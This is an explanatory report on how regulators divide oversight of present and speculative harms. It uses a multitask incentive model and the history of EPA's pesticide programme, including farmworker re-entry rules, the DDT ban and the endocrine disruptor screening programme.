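# How Regulators Have Organised Oversight of Present and Speculative Harms from One Technology

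## Present harms, speculative harms and the ways to divide them between offices

An agency that oversees a technology often has to deal with present and speculative harms at once. A pesticide may be poisoning the people who pick this season's crop and also seeping into groundwater, where it might cause cancers in thirty years. Both problems need the same toxicologists, inspectors and budget, and governments have tried several ways of dividing the work. The regulators of pesticides, genetic engineering, medicines and the electricity grid have had their arrangements for decades, long enough to see results. Governments that are now building bodies to oversee artificial intelligence face the same choice with a much shorter record to learn from.

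### What counts as present and what counts as speculative

Present harm is damage that is already occurring and that investigators can trace to the technology, such as when a farmworker falls ill after walking into a freshly sprayed orchard. Speculative harm is damage that is plausible but delayed, rare or not yet observed, so people dispute its size or even its existence. An example is an epidemic started by a bacterium that was genetically altered in a laboratory. Calling a harm speculative does not imply that the worry is foolish.

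Present and speculative harms are the ends of a scale, and most hazards sit somewhere between them. Officials who approve medicines know from experience that some will turn out, years later, to injure patients in ways the trials were too small or too short to reveal, but they cannot say which medicines or how many patients. By contrast, the hazard from engineered bacteria was hypothetical when American scientists and officials first wrote safety rules for such experiments in the 1970s, and nobody had fallen ill from the bacteria. A harm can also move along the scale as evidence comes in, so its position depends partly on how hard people have looked for it.

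### Four designs

A mandate is a task that a law or government assigns to an agency. When a technology leads to mandates for both present and speculative harm, governments can arrange them in four basic ways.

In a merged design, one office handles both kinds of harm with the same staff and budget, much as the pesticide office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does with poisonings and long-run contamination. In an internal split, separate offices or committees within one agency handle the two kinds of harm. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, one office approves new drugs and another studies them once they are on sale. In a split between agencies, each agency handles a different kind of harm or different products of the same technology, as three US agencies do with genetically engineered crops. An outside monitor is a second body that the deciding agency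 must consult, or that can block its decision. Federal wildlife agencies have this role when an EPA decision on a pesticide could affect an endangered species.

Product regulators distinguish premarket review, the examination of a product before a company may sell it, from post-market surveillance, the search for harms afterwards. The two stages do not match present and speculative harms neatly, because surveillance staff who count current injuries also detect the first signs of delayed ones.

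Real arrangements mix the designs. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority*, policymakers routinely confuse three separate matters: how centralised an authority is, whether it overlaps with another agency's, and whether the agencies must coordinate. When two agencies share oversight of a technology, both may claim the same product, or neither may.

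### Why one mandate crowds out another

Crowding out happens when one mandate takes staff, money or attention from another. The usual suspicion is that present harms crowd out speculative ones, because present harms have victims, press coverage and statistics that can be tracked. But a committee can also spend its time on a frightening possibility while ordinary accidents go unstudied, particularly if it was created in response to that fear.

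The standard economic account of this comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They studied an employer (the principal) who gives a worker (the agent) several tasks and can reward each only through some imperfect measure of the result. A stripped-down version is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose an office has to follow up poisoning reports and also study groundwater. It puts effort e₁ into the poisonings and e₂ into the groundwater, and each unit of effort earns it a reward, b₁ or b₂. For an agency the reward might be a bigger budget or a quiet hearing in the legislature. Effort has a cost:

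cost = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 + k·e₁·e₂

The squared terms mean that each extra hour is harder to find than the last. The final term links the two tasks. If k is between 0 and 1, work on one task makes hours for the other harder to find, as happens when both need the same ten toxicologists.

The office adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns. That gives two conditions, b₁ = e₁ + k·e₂ and b₂ = e₂ + k·e₁, and solving them for the groundwater work yields

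e₂ = (b₂ − k·b₁)/(1 − k²)

If b₂ is smaller than k·b₁ the formula turns negative, and since nobody can put in less than no effort, e₂ is zero. Two separate offices, one for each task, would have no shared cost, and each would simply match its effort to its own reward. With k = 0.5 and b₁ = 1, the results are these:

| Reward for groundwater work (b₂) | One office: poisonings, groundwater | Two offices: poisonings, groundwater |
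|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 | 1, 0.8 |

In the middle row, groundwater work is rewarded half as much as poisonings work and gets no effort. Groundwater work can also lose effort without anyone deciding to neglect it. If b₂ stays at 0.8 and the legislature raises b₁ from 1 to 1.2, perhaps by setting a strict deadline for poisoning reports, groundwater effort falls from 0.4 to about 0.27, even though the groundwater mandate has not changed.

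The top row shows that separation achieves nothing if b₂ is zero. A new agency for long-run hazards will do as little as the old office did if nobody funds, questions or sues it. The comparison also somewhat overstates the advantage of separation, because the two offices in the bottom row together supply 1.8 units of effort against the single office's 1.2, and the extra effort has to be funded.

There are two other ways to change the outcome without splitting the office. One is to weaken the reward for the easy task. With both rewards at 0.5, the single office gives each task a third of a unit. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why employers often pay a flat wage even when they can measure output well. The other depends on k, which is negative if the tasks help each other because the same medical records serve both. At k = −0.5, with b₁ = 1 and no reward for groundwater,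 the single office still gives groundwater 0.67 units as a by-product, while a separate groundwater office gives it nothing.

### Biber on goals that are hard to measure

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this reasoning to American government. He argued that agencies will do too little on hard-to-measure goals that conflict with easily measured ones. Congress can reward or punish an agency through hearings, budgets and changes to its powers, but these tools are imprecise and take up lawmakers' time. Biber also argued that the distortion appears even when the agency's staff want exactly what Congress wants and no industry has captured them. A neglected mandate is therefore weak evidence of capture on its own.

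Biber's main example was the US Forest Service. Congress set it up around 1900 to protect water supplies and produce timber, then added wildlife, recreation and other goals to its duties in 1960 and 1976. Logging on the national forests nevertheless reached historic highs in the 1980s, and the Service was slow to collect information on the spotted owl, a bird that depends on the old forests where the logging took place. Biber acknowledged the rival explanation that congressional committees and President Reagan were asking for the timber, but argued that the staff's shared training and outlook also held back the wildlife work. The history supports both explanations, and this one case cannot show how much each contributed.

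In principle, an agency could stop neglecting a goal by learning to measure it, but some goals are too expensive to measure. In the 1980s, one researcher estimated that full yearly figures for a single bird species in one national forest would cost more than a million dollars a year. Agencies also attract staff by offering a clear mission, and people who joined for one mission are slow to invest in measuring another. Speculative harm fits Biber's description of neglected goals unusually well, since nobody has observed the harm and so there is nothing to count.

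Each remedy for an agency that neglects one of its goals has drawbacks. Congress can take a decision back, as it did in 1964 when it reserved to itself the power to designate wilderness areas, but lawmakers delegate decisions because they lack the time to make them. Congress can also split an agency, as it did in 1974 when it separated the safety regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. Biber thought this remedy had narrow uses because many tasks overlap. Separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing on the same hillside would need a fourth to settle their disputes, and that agency would again have to balance competing goals. A third option is to order agencies to study the goal they neglect. Since 1970 federal agencies have had to write environmental impact statements before major projects, and by 2002 they were producing about 500 a year along with some 50,000 shorter assessments.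 Biber concluded that the requirement changed agencies mostly where lawsuits or public pressure backed it.

### Outside monitors that advise and outside monitors that block

The mildest form of outside monitor has only the right to have its comments considered. DeShazo and Freeman (2005), in *Public Agencies As Lobbyists*, studied the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydroelectric dams. FERC was supposed to weigh the environment against power production, but for years it put quick licensing first. In 1986 Congress told it to take the comments of fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. According to Biber's account of the study, FERC then attached more environmental conditions to licences, and the increase was associated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies.

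Their statistics left out the effect of lawsuits, so the courts may deserve part of the credit. Other studies of the same licences had similar findings, though. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) analysed 933 recommendations on 72 dam projects that FERC relicensed between 1980 and 1996. It found that the 1986 law substantially altered FERC's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process* used data from nearly 500 licences from 1983 to 2005 and found that legislative and institutional constraints had by far the largest influence.

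An agency can still ignore advice, and advisers may prefer to avoid a public dispute with a fellow agency. A monitor with the power to block is stronger. The White House budget office can hold up regulations whose costs exceed their benefits, although it depends on the president's support. Under the Endangered Species Act, agencies must consult the federal wildlife service about projects that could wipe out a species, and citizens can sue when the consultation is poor. Biber rated this the most effective tool. For example, after litigation over the spotted owl, the Forest Service's timber output dropped and its spending on wildlife rose.

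Dividing oversight between offices causes delay and litigation. When the Port of Oakland in California wanted to deepen its harbour, several agencies with narrow missions each held a veto, and years of review failed to settle whether the dredging could go ahead. An office set up to monitor a neglected goal can also become so effective that the other goals are neglected instead.

### When dividing is worse than combining

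In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) found that, across a broad set of US federal agencies, those with more programmes performed worse on average. Much of the poorer performance came from programmes that required an agency to support and restrain the same target, for instance by promoting an industry while also policing it. Staff in such agencies were less sure how their work connected to the agency's priorities.

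The clearest figures in this line of research come from Carrigan's 2012 dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*, which covers 144 agencies and 1,062 programmes. It measures performance with scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office used between 2002 and 2008 to rate nearly every federal programme from 0 to 100 on how well it met its goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with some other function averaged 47.90, while the other 106 averaged 56.94. The gap remained, at about 9.5 points, after Carrigan allowed for funding and the agencies' political leanings.

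Within the 38 mixed agencies, however, the regulatory and non-regulatory programmes had almost the same scores, 49.00 and 48.23. If one function had been depriving the other of resources, their scores should have diverged. The figures suggest that both suffered.

The scores have weaknesses. Agencies with more conservative reputations scored higher under a Republican administration, and Heinrich (2012) found that, among 95 health programmes, those with better evidence of their results received higher ratings. A scheme that rewards measurability is poorly suited to showing whether agencies neglect what they cannot measure. Carrigan's data also separate regulation from other work, and provide no direct evidence about present and speculative harm. An office that handles both harms of a single pesticide restrains the same manufacturer in both roles, so the conflict that Carrigan found most damaging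 need not arise there, and a shortage of staff is a more likely problem.

Carrigan nevertheless warned against assuming that splitting an agency solves the problem. Separating conflicting missions can cause coordination failures, and ranking them can cause neglect of whichever comes last. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) supports this with a formal model in which unclear priorities do damage, but one agency can still do better than two when the tasks behind the goals depend on each other.

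One example is the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore oil drilling, leased the seabed and collected the royalties. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the US interior secretary blamed the agency's conflicting missions and divided it into three. Carrigan found that the royalty collectors and drilling regulators had worked apart since the agency's creation in 1982, so the collectors could hardly have corrupted the regulators. Their separation mainly hurt royalty collection. Leasing and safety regulation were closely linked, and Carrigan saw a greater risk there that political pressure for more drilling would weaken safety.

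Narrow missions are also a problem for speculative harms in particular. Lee (2016), in *Beyond Agency Core Mission*, pointed out that if every agency sticks to its central task, no agency is responsible for some hazards until a crisis exposes the gap. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, reviewed the research and concluded that factors such as how near divisions sit to each other and which professions their staff come from can reinforce or undo a formal split.

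### How to tell whether a mandate lost out

Overall scores are a poor guide to any single agency. Krause (2025), in *Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance*, notes that events beyond an agency's control can make it look bad, and that measures of separate tasks do not add up to a measure of the whole. It works better to compare the two mandates by whether each had legal deadlines, how many staff and how much money each received, and how much work each finished, such as reviews completed or injury reports followed up.

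A large difference on those counts shows that one side got less, but not why. Crowding out is one possible reason, but there are others. The whole agency may have been short of money, in which case both sides should have slowed together. The science of a slow hazard may take longer. Lawmakers or a president may have preferred inaction, as some did with the national forests. The hazard may also have been small and the low effort sensible, which is hard to judge when the harm has never occurred.

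Timing helps to distinguish these explanations. If work on long-run hazards shrank just after work on present harms gained a deadline or a new source of fees, crowding out becomes the likelier explanation, especially if staff moved from one to the other. If a government then created a separate office and the long-run work still did not get done, the term to examine in the simple model is b₂, the reward for that work, which nobody had provided.

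## Pesticides and farmworkers: one agency for poisoning and for long-run contamination

EPA's pesticide office handles both the poisoning of farmworkers and long-run contamination. Because EPA grew out of public alarm about pollution, one might expect its staff to have worried about birds, rivers and cancer while poisonings in the fields went on as before. This is the reverse of the usual suspicion about merged offices, which is that immediate harms will crowd out long-run ones.

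### From the Department of Agriculture to EPA

In 1947 Congress passed the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, which was mainly a labelling law. It required companies to register pesticides with the Department of Agriculture before selling them. According to *30 Years Since Silent Spring* (Guerrero 1992), testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the department concentrated on products that did not work or that were immediately dangerous to the user. Until 1964 the department could not refuse a registration. A manufacturer could register a product against its advice, and the department then had to prove harm in enforcement proceedings.

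The FDA set tolerances, the maximum residue of each pesticide allowed on food, and the Interior Department studied how pesticides affected fish and wildlife. The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* brought registration, tolerances and the wildlife studies together in the new EPA. President Nixon argued that one agency should trace pollutants such as pesticides as they move through air, water and land.

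The plan left the testing of food for residues with the FDA and the Department of Agriculture. It also expressly excluded the Bureau of Occupational Safety and Health, a unit of the health department. Later in 1970 Congress made the Labor Department responsible for workplace hazards through the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which was prompted partly by concern about pesticide poisoning. Under this division, which lasted less than four years, the Labor Department's new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was to protect people at work and EPA was to protect food, water and wildlife.

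### The DDT decision and its substitutes

The Department of Agriculture cancelled many uses of the insecticide DDT in 1969 and 1970, according to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History*. On June 14, 1972, EPA's first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, cancelled nearly all the rest. The hearing examiner had recommended keeping the uses that the Department of Agriculture considered essential.

Ruckelshaus's opinion, which EPA (1972) published in the Federal Register, covered both present and speculative harms. DDT lasts for years in soil, travels far from where farmers spray it and builds up in the food chain. Researchers had found thinner eggshells in both laboratory and wild birds, so some of the damage was already happening. The threat to people was more speculative. DDT caused tumours in mice, but Ruckelshaus called the possibility of human cancer "remote and unquantifiable" at that point.

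DDT's defenders, including the Department of Agriculture, replied that ending its use would cause a present harm, because farmers would switch to organophosphates. These insecticides disable an enzyme the nerves need and are far more poisonous on contact than DDT. Ruckelshaus accepted this. The main substitute, methyl parathion, was highly toxic, and four people had died when growers began using it on tobacco. Organophosphates accounted for almost half of reported pesticide poisonings, and a survey in Texas suggested that poisonings had risen significantly as they replaced older chemicals. Ruckelshaus ruled that these dangers could not justify using DDT indefinitely, but that protecting the environment in the long run could be "a short-term threat to human health".

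The DDT ban did not take effect until December 31, 1972, for uses where methyl parathion was the substitute. According to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972), one reason for the delay was to give EPA, the Department of Agriculture and state farm advisers time to train the people who would use methyl parathion. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1973).

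It is hard to call this neglect, since Ruckelshaus discussed the acute danger at length and changed the timetable because of it. But the remedy was limited to six months of instruction for people who spray. Pickers who touch the leaves days later need a rule about when they may enter the field.

It is unclear how many extra poisonings the ban caused. DDT use had already fallen from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, and about 86 percent of the DDT sold in 1970 was used on cotton. The later dispute over pickers concerned fruit and tobacco, whose growers pointed out that DDT was already off their fields by 1971 and that organophosphates had long been in use. The ban probably replaced a long-run harm with an acute one in cotton, but did so much less in the orchards.

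### The fight over who would protect pickers

The usual protection for pickers is a re-entry interval, a period after spraying during which employers must keep workers out of the field. The right length depends on how fast the residue breaks down, which varies with crop and rainfall. One proposal set the interval for parathion on oranges at 14 days in dry regions and three days in wet ones.

According to GAO (1975), Nixon asked the Labor Department to write standards in February 1972. Farmworkers' representatives petitioned for an emergency standard in September, and the labour secretary refused in October because the data were inadequate. A government task group suggested re-entry intervals for 22 pesticides in November, withdrew them in December and abandoned them in February 1973, concluding that no agency yet had the science to set uniform intervals. OSHA's advisory committee voted unanimously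 that there was no emergency.

The farmworkers sued in March. A White House counsellor then suggested that OSHA issue a single emergency standard as a defence against the lawsuit, and that EPA take main responsibility for protecting workers in future. On May 1, 1973, OSHA published an emergency standard for 21 organophosphates, using the intervals that the task group had withdrawn. The farmworkers dropped their suit. The chairman of OSHA's pesticide subcommittee resigned in protest, and growers' associations filed petitions in ten federal appeals circuits. OSHA withdrew the standard in June, before it took effect, and on June 29 issued another that covered only 12 pesticides, with shorter intervals for most of them. A court suspended the second standard, so neither ever protected any workers.

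On January 9, 1974, the Fifth Circuit ruled for the growers in *Florida Peach Growers Association, Inc. v. United States Department of Labor*. An emergency standard skips public notice and hearings, and the law allows it only where workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. The judges agreed that the chemicals were toxic, but the record mostly showed headaches, nausea and vomiting among a fairly small number of pickers, and no one had conclusively traced a death to residues.

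The government had also cited an estimate of 800 deaths and 80,000 injuries a year from pesticides, which GAO traced to a 1969 Senate hearing. An FDA official had estimated 150 to 200 reported deaths a year, and the subcommittee's chairman had heard that the true number was about four times as high. The official did not reject that, and guessed that there were 100 illnesses for every death, though he called the ratio indefensible. The chairman multiplied these figures to get the estimate.

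Poisonings were certainly undercounted, and one interview study in the record suggested that California's compensation statistics captured only one case in 50 or one in 100. The Fifth Circuit's inference that workers had not reported these illnesses because they were minor is doubtful. In *Pesticides and environmental injustice in the USA*, Donley, Bullard and colleagues (2022), several of whom work for advocacy groups, describe farmworkers who avoid clinics even when seriously injured because they lack insurance or fear retaliation. The judges did say that the record supported some kind of standard, and they left OSHA free to write an ordinary one.

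OSHA took no further action. EPA had announced in July 1973 that it meant to regulate farmworkers' exposure, and the two agencies had held joint hearings that summer. On May 10, 1974, EPA issued a general standard for all agricultural pesticides, with specific re-entry intervals for 12 of them, only nine of which had been on OSHA's original list of 21.

### The clause that displaced OSHA

Section 4(b)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act removes the Labor Department's power over working conditions where another federal agency is using its own legal authority to set or enforce safety rules. Those rules need not be as strict as OSHA's would have been, so even a modest EPA rule was enough to displace OSHA.

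Farmworkers' organisations challenged the result, arguing that Congress had not written pesticide law to protect workers and that, even if it had, OSHA should still be able to act. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in *Organized Migrants in Community Action, Inc. v. Brennan* (1975). Congress had rewritten the pesticide law in 1972, telling EPA to register only products without unreasonable risk "to man or the environment" and making pesticide misuse punishable for the first time. A Senate committee had called farmers and farmworkers "the most obvious object of the bill's protection".

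The judges also gave practical reasons for having one agency oversee both harms. A pesticide that is safe for workers' skin and lungs might be very poisonous to other living things, and EPA, unlike the labour secretary, could weigh one danger against the other. Duplicating EPA's expertise would also waste money.

At the hearing, the farmworkers' lawyers admitted they had sued because they thought EPA's enforcement powers were too weak. In setting fines, EPA had to consider the size of the business and whether the employer could stay in business. Environmental Law Reporter's *More Pesticide Power* (1975) suggested a deeper reason for the suit, that EPA seemed more open to pressure from the pesticide lobby than the union-backed Labor Department did. The House had just narrowly defeated an amendment that would have let the Department of Agriculture veto EPA's pesticide decisions.

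The farmworkers had reason to fear EPA, but they seem to have trusted the Labor Department too much. The department had refused their petition in 1972 and cut its list of pesticides after growers objected. It then argued in court that EPA had taken the job away from it.

### From the 1974 rule to the present standard

In July 1992, eighteen years after EPA's rule, Guerrero said that some pesticides still had no specified re-entry time and that the time for others was too short. Guerrero also said that the required protective clothing was inadequate for some of the more toxic products, and that employers still did not have to give workers basic information about the chemicals around them.

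Later that year EPA issued the Worker Protection Standard. *Fields of inequity*, a study of migrant farmworkers in Maryland, summarises its requirements as safety training, notice of spraying, protective equipment, re-entry intervals, washing supplies and emergency medical help. The 1992 version let employers wait five days before training a new worker and repeat the training only every five years. Since the 2015 revision, according to *Benefits, Facilitators, Barriers, and Strategies to Improve Pesticide Protective Behaviors*, employers must train workers before they start and every year. EPA also set a minimum age of 18 for people who handle pesticides, with an exemption for the owner's family.

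In 2020 EPA narrowed the zone around spraying equipment that the 2015 rule required people to stay out of. A federal court blocked the change, and in October 2024 EPA largely restored the original zone. Manufacturers had been free to print labels only in English, but a law Congress passed in December 2022 phases in Spanish safety instructions, starting with the most dangerous products.

The rules are much fuller than in 1974, but employers do not always follow them. Donley and colleagues collected surveys in which between 14 and 65 percent of farmworkers said they had received no pesticide safety instruction from their employer. In one North Carolina survey, a quarter said an employer had asked them to enter a field too soon after spraying.

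### Data, growers and penalties

Poor data explains the early delay well, but the later delay less well. The government's own scientists did not trust their re-entry times, and conditions did vary between regions. However, EPA issued intervals 15 months after the task group had said that no agency could, and the federal institute for occupational health had told OSHA that the proposed intervals were as valid as the science permitted. By 1992 EPA had spent about 20 years collecting data on older pesticides, so gaps in the re-entry times also reflected which data it had chosen to request first.

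Growers' opposition led OSHA to withdraw its first standard and shorten the list in its second. But growers would have opposed either agency, and they defeated OSHA before EPA had issued anything. Their resistance is therefore weak evidence of whether the merged design was a mistake.

Weak penalties are the explanation that best fits the later record, because the poisonings continued after the rules existed. Guerrero reported EPA's estimate that agricultural workers might suffer more than 27,000 acute illnesses and injuries a year from pesticides. Employers who broke the rules seldom paid fines, and the fines were often too low to deter anyone. State agriculture departments, which are also meant to support farming, typically carry out the Worker Protection Standard. It is unclear whether OSHA would have enforced it better. OSHA might have brought stronger powers, but it would have faced the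 same scattered workplaces and workers afraid to complain.

### Did contamination crowd out poisoning?

In 1987 EPA published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained under existing controls. They ranked workers' exposure to chemicals joint first with indoor radon for cancer risk, and rated it high for other health effects. They also listed it among the problems where the risk was high and EPA's effort was low.

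However, the category covered factories as well as farms, and factory workers were mostly OSHA's responsibility, so EPA's low effort was partly what the law intended. The rankings also rested on expert judgement because the data were poor. More importantly, the list of high risks that received low effort also included "other pesticide risks", such as runoff and leaching into groundwater, which suggests that work on long-run contamination was not taking effort away from protecting workers.

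The rest of the record also shows that both sides were short of resources. GAO's *Federal Pesticide Registration Program* (1975) found that companies had never submitted studies of birth defects, reproduction or genetic changes for many pesticides on sale. EPA had to register about 46,000 products by October 1976 and told GAO that it would waive some of the required data because it lacked staff and time. The pesticide programme shrank from 829 full-time staff in 1980 to 555 in 1985. By March 1992, some 20 years after Congress ordered a review of older pesticides, EPA had finished reviewing two of 19,000 products. Some studies of whether pesticides reach groundwater had gone unreviewed for five years.

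One long-run duty, food safety, did get ahead of protecting farmworkers. When Congress made EPA speed up its review in 1988, the agency started with chemicals used on food crops because it assumed they exposed the most people, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Reducing Pesticide Risks* (2020). A 1996 law then gave EPA ten years to reassess about 9,700 food tolerances, and EPA finished in 2007. The law also required a reasonable certainty that residues would not harm consumers. For people exposed at work, EPA still weighs the risk against the pesticide's economic benefits, a difference that Donley and colleagues call a double standard. Farmworkers had neither the stricter legal test nor a deadline like the one for food tolerances. Crowding out would produce this pattern, but GAO's staffing figures cover the whole programme and cannot show whether anyone moved from one task to the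 other.

The food reviews also helped farmworkers. EPA targeted organophosphates early because of the risk to children. Of the 47 active ingredients on the market when the review began, EPA and the manufacturers withdrew 17 outright. EPA lengthened re-entry intervals for others and phased out azinphos-methyl partly because of the danger to farmworkers. The EPA Alumni Association, whose members ran these programmes, reports that unintentional poisonings fell by 70 percent between 1994 and 2004. A separate agency for farmworkers would have had no power to take those chemicals off the market.

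## Pesticides, hormone disruption and endangered species: long-run duties inside a licensing office

The 1996 law that made EPA reassess its food tolerances also told the agency to test every pesticide for hormone disruption. By 2021, when 1,315 pesticides were registered, it had ordered hormone screening for 52 chemicals. The Endangered Species Act also requires EPA to consult federal wildlife agencies about pesticides that might harm protected plants and animals. For most of its history, EPA has met that duty in fewer than one in twenty decisions. Alongside these long-run duties, EPA's pesticide staff spend much of their time on licence applications, many of which come with a fee and a deadline.

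### Fees, deadlines and re-review

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide, or to add a crop to an existing label, sends EPA its test results and a proposed label. EPA must register the product if it works and poses no unreasonable risk. Since Congress passed the Pesticide Registration Improvement Act in 2004, most companies have paid a fee for larger applications, and the law sets a time limit for each type of decision. Companies with products already on the market pay a separate annual fee, which mainly funds the re-review of older pesticides. Congress has told EPA to collect about $42 million a year from these fees. Together, the two fees cover roughly a third of the pesticide programme's costs, and Congress pays the rest.

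The fee law bars EPA from charging application fees if Congress gives the programme less than $166 million, so that fees do not replace public money. Congress gave the programme about $138 million for the 2025 fiscal year but let EPA keep charging, according to EPA's *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* (2026).

EPA missed its deadline on 65 percent of the 1,731 fee-paid decisions it completed that year, and on 83 percent of those for conventional pesticides, which are mostly synthetic chemicals. Before Congress renewed the fee law in 2022, EPA and an applicant could agree to move a due date for any reason, so a slow decision did not have to count as late. Congress then narrowed the permitted reasons, and only 3 percent of the decisions completed in 2025 had a renegotiated date.

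EPA must also re-review each pesticide at least every 15 years. Staff collect missing data, publish a draft risk assessment and then issue an interim decision, which can add restrictions to the label. EPA makes a final decision only after assessing the effects on endangered species and considering hormone disruption. The first round covered 726 cases, each an ingredient or a group of related ones, and was due by October 1, 2022. Shortly before that date, EPA confirmed in *Pesticide Registration Review Deadline* (2022) that pesticides with unfinished reviews could stay on the market. Congress then gave the agency four more years (EPA, 2023).

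A company cannot sell a new product until EPA approves it, so it has good reason to complain when EPA misses the deadline. When a re-review is late, the product stays on sale and the manufacturer loses nothing.

By September 2025 EPA had issued interim or final decisions in 639 of the 799 cases then due, or 80 percent. Final decisions were much rarer. In April 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that often sues EPA, counted roughly 150 final decisions among the original 726 cases, most of them for antimicrobials and for products with low use or low toxicity. It blamed the gap on EPA's failure to deal with hormone disruption and endangered species. That explanation matches EPA's own procedure, in which those two subjects separate an interim decision from a final one.

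### Two tiers of hormone tests

Hormone disruptors, also called endocrine disruptors, are chemicals that mimic, block or otherwise interfere with hormones. Scientists suspect them of contributing to infertility, some cancers and learning disabilities, and small hormonal disturbances during pregnancy can have lasting effects. In 1996 Congress told EPA to have a screening programme running by August 1999 and to test all pesticides for effects like those of oestrogen, but it set no deadline for finishing the tests.

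EPA created the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program in 1998 on the advice of a committee of scientists, companies and campaign groups. The committee recommended going further than the law required by covering male and thyroid hormones as well as oestrogen, wildlife as well as people, and other chemicals besides pesticides. EPA accepted this and ended up with a list of about 10,000 chemicals.

Testing has two tiers. Tier 1 is a set of 11 laboratory tests that show whether a chemical can interact with one of the three hormone systems. Tier 2 tests show whether the interaction does harm, and at what dose. EPA orders the manufacturer to run the tests and submit the results.

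EPA's internal watchdog examined the results in *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021). Its figures for the two batches of chemicals that EPA had selected by then were as follows:

| Batch | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| List 1, published in 2009: 52 chemicals after 15 dropped out | EPA ordered tests and reviewed the results in 2015 | EPA scientists recommended tests for 18 pesticides; EPA had ordered no wildlife tests |
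| List 2, published in 2013: 109 chemicals, of which 41 were pesticides | No orders, although a House committee had asked for 25 a year from 2011 | No chemicals selected |

The 52 chemicals were about 4 percent of the pesticides registered in 2020. The register had grown by 48 percent since 1999, so EPA was adding pesticides much faster than it was screening them.

EPA's own scientists had examined the screening results and recommended further tests for 18 pesticides, including wildlife tests for 17. Managers had the data on those 17 re-examined with a new method that had not gone through public comment, instead of ordering the wildlife tests. A draft of the re-examination concluded that no wildlife tests were necessary. Managers did not apply the new method to the pesticides for which the scientists had recommended no further tests, and the EPA Office of Inspector General warned that this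 could look biased.

The programme had $7.5 million in the 2021 fiscal year, which budget officials thought could support at least seven full-time staff. It had only about four, so money was not the immediate constraint. One employee told the inspectors that previous leaders had instructed staff to act as if the programme had been cut from the budget, even though Congress had funded it. EPA's written reply acknowledged that earlier leaders had tried not to implement the programme fully. This supports the employee's account, although the reply came from an official of a new administration, who had little reason to defend the old one.

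### Hormone effects found in ordinary reviews

EPA did more about hormone disruption than the screening figures suggest. Between August 1999 and September 2009, it regulated 79 of 1,095 pesticides based on hormone effects during its ordinary reviews. In its reply to the inspectors, EPA added that it had used hormone-related effects in human health assessments for more than 100 conventional pesticides and had laboratory data on oestrogen and male hormones for about 500.

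*Failure to Launch* (2022), a critical history of the programme, nevertheless reported that EPA had not found a single pesticide to be an endocrine disruptor or taken any regulatory action. Both accounts can be true if the history describes the special programme and EPA describes everything else it does. Ordinary reviews rely on studies such as animal reproduction tests, which can reveal a harm without identifying the hormone responsible.

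The 79 cases show that ordinary reviews caught some of the danger, but not what dedicated tests would have found in the other 1,016 pesticides. Leaving the special programme understaffed would have been sensible if ordinary reviews caught most of the danger. But about a third of the List 1 chemicals went on to a Tier 2 recommendation, so EPA's scientists evidently did not think the existing studies were enough.

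EPA's main explanation for the delay is that it had long lacked methods for testing thousands of chemicals quickly and cheaply (EPA, 2024). This explains the early years well, because Congress had required validated tests, meaning tests that give reliable and relevant results in different laboratories, and EPA did not have the Tier 1 set ready until October 2009. It explains less of the delay after that. The tests were still slow and expensive and used many animals, so there was a case for holding back the List 2 orders while EPA developed automated cell tests and computer models. But the lack of fast screening does not explain why EPA failed to follow up on 18 pesticides it had already screened. EPA also cites weak support from leaders and repeated presidential proposals to abolish the programme's budget, which are better explanations for that failure.

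### A separate office and its own money

The hormone programme was not fully inside a licensing office until October 2020, so that placement probably does not fully explain its troubles. Before then, EPA effectively divided the work between its pesticide office and a separate science policy office. The programme missed its deadlines even though it had its own funds, which came to $86.6 million between 1999 and 2009, according to *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls* (2011), an earlier report by the same inspectors. This resembles the top row of the table of rewards in the simple model of two tasks, where a separate office does nothing because nobody rewards the work.

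The 1996 law gave EPA ten years to finish reassessing food tolerances but set a deadline only for starting hormone testing. EPA completed the reassessment but not the hormone testing. The difference in deadlines probably mattered, but so did the science, because staff reassessing tolerances could use established studies, while those testing for hormone disruption first had to develop the tests.

### Two lawsuits over hormone testing

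The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in August 1999 after EPA failed to get the programme running on time. In a 2001 settlement, EPA agreed to publish its first list of chemicals in 2002 and to validate its tests between 2003 and 2005. The tasks it had completed by 2011 were about four and a half to six years late, and it was still validating four of the five Tier 2 tests. One test due in December 2004 remained unvalidated in 2022, according to *Failure to Launch*. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that EPA had postponed one oestrogen test in small steps, in nine of the eleven updates it sent to the group, for a total delay of four and a half years. A manager said that nobody in the programme had understood how hard validation would be until years after the settlement. The programme made some progress after Congress demanded reports in 2007 and set dates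 for certain tasks in 2009.

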